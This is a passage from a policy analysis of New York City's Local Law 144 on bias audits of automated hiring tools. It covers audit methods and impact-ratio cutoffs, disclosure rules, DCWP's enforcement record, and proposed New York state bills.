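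About 75% of the reports used historical data (records of the tool's real use), and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the type in the other 9%. DCWP allows test data when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. It set no standards for such data, "to allow for flexibility and development of best practices". As a result, one audit used applicant scores from a random-number function. Random scores will usually produce similar rates for every group, whether or not the tool is biased.

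The rules set no limit on how old historical data can be. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the previous year's, which leaves little point in auditing every year. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspected that some audits used data from outside New York. They recommend limiting audits to the past 12 months and to hiring relevant to the city. This would make the results more relevant but leave auditors with fewer applicants and less stable ratios.

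### Cutoffs the audit did not test

Employers can also set different cutoffs for the same scores. One may interview everyone who scores above five out of ten, while another considers only those with nine or more. Schwarz warned that a tool might show no disparate impact at one cutoff and a clear disparate impact at another. In this invented example, the same 200 applicants keep the same scores and only the cutoff changes.

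| Cutoff | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Median | 54 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 0.85 |
| High | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.50 |

For a scoring tool, DCWP requires the audit to compare only how often each group scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 15% of applicants can therefore publish a ratio of 0.85 even if women make that cutoff half as often as men. Schwarz wanted DCWP to prohibit employers from using a tool in a way that differed materially from the audited use, and to make them disclose and explain any remaining differences. DCWP did not add either requirement. He also gave the example of an auditor testing a tool on working hours from payroll records when applicants report their own hours. For tools that select applicants themselves, the audit is closer to actual use because the selection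 rate reflects the employer's cutoff, unless the auditor has pooled employers with different cutoffs.

DCWP compared groups' average scores in its first draft of the rules and switched to the median in its second. Before the rules were final, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) at Holistic AI, a company that audits hiring tools, examined both measures in the paper *Local Law 144*. They showed that two groups can have the same average and the same median while one has far more very high and very low scores. Both measures then give a perfect 1.00, although a high cutoff would select mostly from the more spread-out group.

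They also tested real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used a cutoff of 50 out of 100. Checking each model for gender and for ethnicity gave 20 comparisons. In three of them, a group's ratio was below 0.8 at the company's cutoff but not at the median. For one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff. In another of the three, the ratios were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.79. In a fourth comparison, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the median. The median was therefore usually adequate in this case, but the company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, where one would expect the two measures to agree.

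Filippi and colleagues proposed measures that account for every possible cutoff, such as the average impact ratio across all of them. But they agreed that if an employer has a fixed cutoff, the auditor should test the tool at that cutoff. Schwarz had asked for something close to this, but DCWP kept the median.

### Low ratios in the published audits

Even the minimal test finds gaps. Gerchick and colleagues report that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that nearly all ratios were above that level, because an audit can contain 23 or more ratios and counts toward the 53% if just one is low. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

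The researchers found that 23% of the sets of comparisons, such as all the racial groups for one tool, had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, a non-White group had done worse than White applicants by that margin. The rest showed no clear pattern, and some of the low ratios may be due to chance in small groups. Several employers also appeared to have posted the same results for HireVue's tools, so the 116 audits are not all separate tests.

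The audits were less uniform than one would expect from a simple test. DCWP's formula divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1.00, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. The formula also gives odd results for software that looks for cheating, because it treats being flagged as an advantage. If a plagiarism detector flags one group twice as often as another, the group flagged more often gets a ratio of 1.00 and the other gets 0.50. Gerchick and colleagues left such tools out of their analysis of the ratios.

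The law sets no pass mark, but one auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool failed. This is the kind of cover for vendors that Schwarz feared in 2020, though it does not show that the tools were biased.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino raise two problems that better ratios would not solve. An audit of the software covers only one step in hiring, so it cannot show whether later interviews widen or narrow the gap, or who gets the job. Auditors also depend on the employer or vendor for their data. The two authors suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited tools and run the software themselves to check that the data match the system in use. DCWP's rules do not provide for such checks.

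## Can applicants learn of a biased tool and do anything about it?

An employer has to post the summary of its bias audit only in the employment section of its own website. The rules create no public register. An applicant has to find the right page, work out which tool the figures describe and decide what to do about them, ideally before the tool has scored anyone.

### What employers must publish

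In January 2023, Schwarz asked DCWP to make employers publish much more than selection rates and impact ratios. The table compares his main requests with DCWP's final rules.

| What the NYCLU wanted published | What the final rules require |
|---|---|
| Vendor, product version and auditor | None of these |
| Traits the tool measures | A list in the notice to candidates, but not in the audit summary |
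| Methods of measuring those traits | Nothing |
| Type and source of the data collected on candidates | Both, on the careers page |
| Origin of the data used in the audit | The source and an explanation |
| Stage of hiring or promotion at which the employer uses the tool | Only the date the employer began using it |
| Cutoffs, weights and other conditions of the test | Nothing |
| Machine-readable formats that people with disabilities can use | A "clear and conspicuous" posting |

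An employer could name the vendor, version and auditor with almost no effort. Without the product's name and version, a reader cannot tell whether two employers are reporting on the same software, or whether the vendor has changed it since the audit. The request for methods is harder to grant, because a vendor could fairly object that a full account would expose trade secrets or help applicants game the tool.

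Schwarz also thought a start date alone was of little use. A large employer might have software that sorts résumés, scores video interviews and ranks staff for promotion, and an applicant cannot tell from the date which of these the audit covers.

DCWP improved on the statute in one respect. The statute lets employers leave details of the data they collect off their websites if they answer written requests within 30 days. Candidates get only ten business days' notice of a tool, so the answer could arrive after the tool has scored them. Read literally, DCWP's rules require employers to post these details on the careers page as well as answer requests.

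### The public repository

In a commentary on the ACLU of Florida's website, the ACLU called the audits "quite difficult to locate" and said it had built a public tracker with the NYCLU for that reason. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tracking Local Law 144 bias audits* dates the tracker to 2023 and lists the ACLU as its parent organisation. The tracker is crowd-sourced, and McCormack and Schwarz invited job applicants to contribute reports the two groups had missed. It also keeps copies of reports that employers posted and later took down.

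An employer can remove an audit summary without breaking the law. It must keep the summary up for at least six months after it last uses the tool, but may then delete it. It may also replace an old audit with a newer one. But McCormack and Schwarz probably wrote at the end of 2023, when enforcement was less than six months old. If an employer used an audited tool in July 2023 and deleted the summary before January 2024, it had either replaced the summary, decided that the tool was exempt, or broken the rules.

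The tracker can include only what employers publish, and few of the employers that Wright and colleagues checked for *Null Compliance* had published an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, about its work with Cornell University and Data & Society, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits and notices. The tracker is therefore more useful to researchers and regulators than to job applicants.

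### The "empty protection"

Although the statute requires notice to "each such employee or candidate", DCWP lets employers notify candidates by post or email, in the job advertisement, or on the careers page. A permanent notice on the careers page appears to satisfy the rule for everyone who applies later, so an employer could score people on the day they apply. This spares employers from holding every application for two weeks, but it leaves candidates no time to ask for an alternative.

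In his January comment, Schwarz objected instead to what happens once a candidate asks for an alternative. Under the statute, the notice must "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation", but DCWP added that nothing in its rules "requires an employer or employment agency to provide an alternative selection process". Schwarz argued that this left candidates with "an empty protection", because employers had no duty to consider their requests, let alone grant them.

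The statute's wording mostly supports DCWP. It lets candidates ask for another process but does not oblige employers to agree. In the same list of duties, the Council set a 30-day deadline for answering requests about data, so it could have required a response here too. But candidates can ask employers for another process without a law, so if the clause is to have any effect, it arguably obliges employers to consider requests in good faith. DCWP could have tried to write that into the rules without obliging employers to grant every request. Schwarz had made a similar request for guidance on acceptable alternatives and on how to give the candidates who use them "equal and timely consideration".

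The clause does more for candidates with disabilities, who may have a right to reasonable accommodation under other laws that DCWP's rules refer to. A candidate without a disability who sees in the audit that the tool favours other groups can ask for a different process, but the employer can ignore the request. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says that employers must inform candidates of a right to "opt out", but the rules give candidates only a right to ask for a different process.

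### DCWP's enforcement record

Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to DCWP. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper.

The auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline directed one caller to the employer accused of the violation. DCWP's website also did not explain clearly how to complain about an AEDT.

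These findings undercut the reassurance that DCWP drew from receiving few complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the Council in June 2025 that the agency "has not received a significant number" of complaints. That would be reassuring if applicants knew about the tools and could reach the agency, but Wright and colleagues had found very few notices, and most of the Comptroller's test callers did not get through.

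The auditors also repeated DCWP's check of 32 companies that had published bias audits. DCWP had taken the companies' names from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, and had found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP has not confirmed these violations, and some may involve the same company. The check also leaves out employers that published nothing.

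DCWP replied to the Comptroller that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

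But DCWP declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. It therefore has little basis for saying that violations are rare.

Mayuga's testimony supports the explanation about resources. She told the Council that DCWP was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues", and that the administration of Bill de Blasio, the mayor when the law passed, had provided no new resources to fill the gap. She described the agency's approach as "education-first". But the Comptroller found that DCWP staff had not used the agency's own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office when they judged possible violations, and a lack of money does not fully explain why they neglected help the agency already had.

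Levine, who took over as commissioner in early 2026, has subpoena power and a larger budget, according to WilmerHale. The subpoena power could matter a great deal for Local Law 144, because DCWP could demand records to check whether an employer with no published audit is really exempt. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws when he set out the city's AI strategy in a speech that autumn. Even so, DCWP does not appear to have announced any fines under Local Law 144 by early December 2026, more than three years after enforcement began.

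### The case for letting applicants sue

In its *Testimony of the New York Civil Liberties Union* (2023), the NYCLU argued that a state bill on hiring algorithms was "unlikely to be enforced" without a private right of action, because the Attorney General and the state's labour department lacked capacity. Like Local Law 144, the bill relied on public bodies for enforcement. The only support the NYCLU cited was a 2018 letter from California's attorney general about a privacy law. DCWP's record since then is better evidence.

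The NYCLU also repeated its 2020 requests for attorneys' fees and protection from retaliation. A private right of action would probably achieve little without them. Someone who never received a notice may be unable to prove they lost money, so few lawyers would take the case unless a losing employer had to pay their fees. An employee who wants a promotion also has a reason not to sue the company that will decide on it.

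Local Law 144 preserves applicants' existing rights to sue, but a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination has to show that it occurred, usually without having seen the employer's data. A missing notice or audit is much easier to prove. However, it is not in itself discrimination, and the law provides only for the city to act on it. If applicants could sue over a missing audit, a court could order the employer to disclose how much weight it gave the tool. Judges might also have to decide whether DCWP's narrow definition of an AEDT fits the statute.

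Businesses fear the cost of such lawsuits. Speaking for the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, opposed a private right of action, arguing that it could "encourage speculative litigation" without making AI safer. He preferred clear standards, cooperation between government and companies, and predictable enforcement. He was addressing a package of newer AI bills before the City Council, but the objection applies to hiring tools too. If a law set damages at $500 per violation, an employer that failed to notify 10,000 applicants could owe $5 million even if its tool was fair.

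That is a serious risk for a mistake on a careers page. A legislature could reduce it by capping damages or giving employers a short time to add a missing notice. The Chamber's alternative depends on a regulator that enforces the rules predictably, which DCWP did not do in the period the Comptroller examined.

The Council discussed the package on 5 October 2026 at a hearing where Levine, former employees of AI companies and workers' advocates spoke. It is unclear whether the NYCLU testified.

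### The demand for a ban

Local Law 144 sets no standard that a tool must meet in its bias audit. In its 2023 testimony, the NYCLU told state legislators that auditing a tool to reveal bias is not enough, and asked them to prohibit any hiring technology with a "significant discriminatory impact" on a group protected by state law. It also wanted bans or moratoria on systems with a high risk of discrimination, such as those that analyse candidates' faces, tone of voice or pace of speech. McCormack and Schwarz made a broader demand, that tools that "show disparate impact" should not be allowed, without requiring that the impact be significant.

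A ban that broad would be hard to justify. If a single impact ratio below 0.8 triggered the ban, employers would have to abandon more than half of the tools in the published audits, some because of the results of a handful of people. Federal discrimination law lets an employer defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that the job requires it, unless a less discriminatory alternative exists. A ban without this defence would prohibit some tools that a court would allow, and the recruiters who replaced them might be no fairer.

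A more reasonable rule would make employers stop using a tool until they have fixed or justified the disparity. State legislators have proposed roughly this.

### The state bills the NYCLU prefers

In its October 2023 testimony, the NYCLU recommended State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal's bill S.7623-A, saying it "implements many of these recommendations". The bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (2023), would have restricted both electronic monitoring at work and automated employment decisions. A year later, in *Testimony by Daniel Schwarz*, Schwarz named it and the Digital Fairness Act as models for the City Council. He was opposing three Council bills on the city government's own use of AI because he thought those bills risked "entrenching ineffective regulation".

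Hoylman-Sigal's bill has a successor, S.185-A, the New York State Senate's *Bossware and Oppressive Technology Act* (2025). It defines an AEDT as a tool that helps to "assist or replace" human decisions, without the word "substantially", so two equally weighted tools would both be covered. An employer would have to:

- commission a yearly assessment that considers every group protected by state law, accessibility, and whether the tool is scientifically valid;
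- submit the assessment or a summary to the state's labour department for a public registry;
- stop using a tool found to have a disparate impact until it has taken reasonable steps to remedy the problem, and justify the tool in writing if it disputes the finding or thinks the remedy is enough;
- notify each candidate directly and explain how to request a process that does not use the tool;
- consider candidates who do not consent to the tool.

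The last duty would give candidates the substance that Schwarz found missing from Local Law 144. The bill also prohibits retaliation and lets candidates sue for damages of $500 per violation.

Employers would have good reason to object to some of the bill's drafting. One clause prohibits using an AEDT to predict a candidate's "behavior, beliefs, intentions, personality, emotional state, or other characteristic". Most hiring tools predict some characteristic, such as job performance, so the clause, read literally, would ban much of the software that the rest of the bill regulates.

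The Digital Fairness Act is mainly a privacy bill. McCormack and Schwarz explain that companies would need people's informed consent before collecting or using their personal information, and that using it to discriminate would be unlawful and an unfair trade practice. The bill would also ban discriminatory digital tools in government. According to LegiList's *S 4276*, it applies to businesses that hold personal information on 500 or more people and covers discrimination in targeted advertising. It could therefore cover software that decides who sees a job advertisement, which Local Law 144 does not. But its summary includes no yearly audit of hiring tools, so the bill would complement a law like S.185-A better than replace it.

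Neither bill has become law. Open States records two further amendments to S.7623 in 2024 but no vote. The Assembly's version reached the Ways and Means Committee that May (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A9315B*, 2024). S.185 went to the Senate Labor Committee in January 2025 and returned there after an amendment in April. The Digital Fairness Act, now S.4276, was in the Senate Internet and Technology Committee in January 2026. LegiScan's *New York Legislature* lists the 2025–2026 session as adjourned, so supporters would have to reintroduce both bills in 2027.
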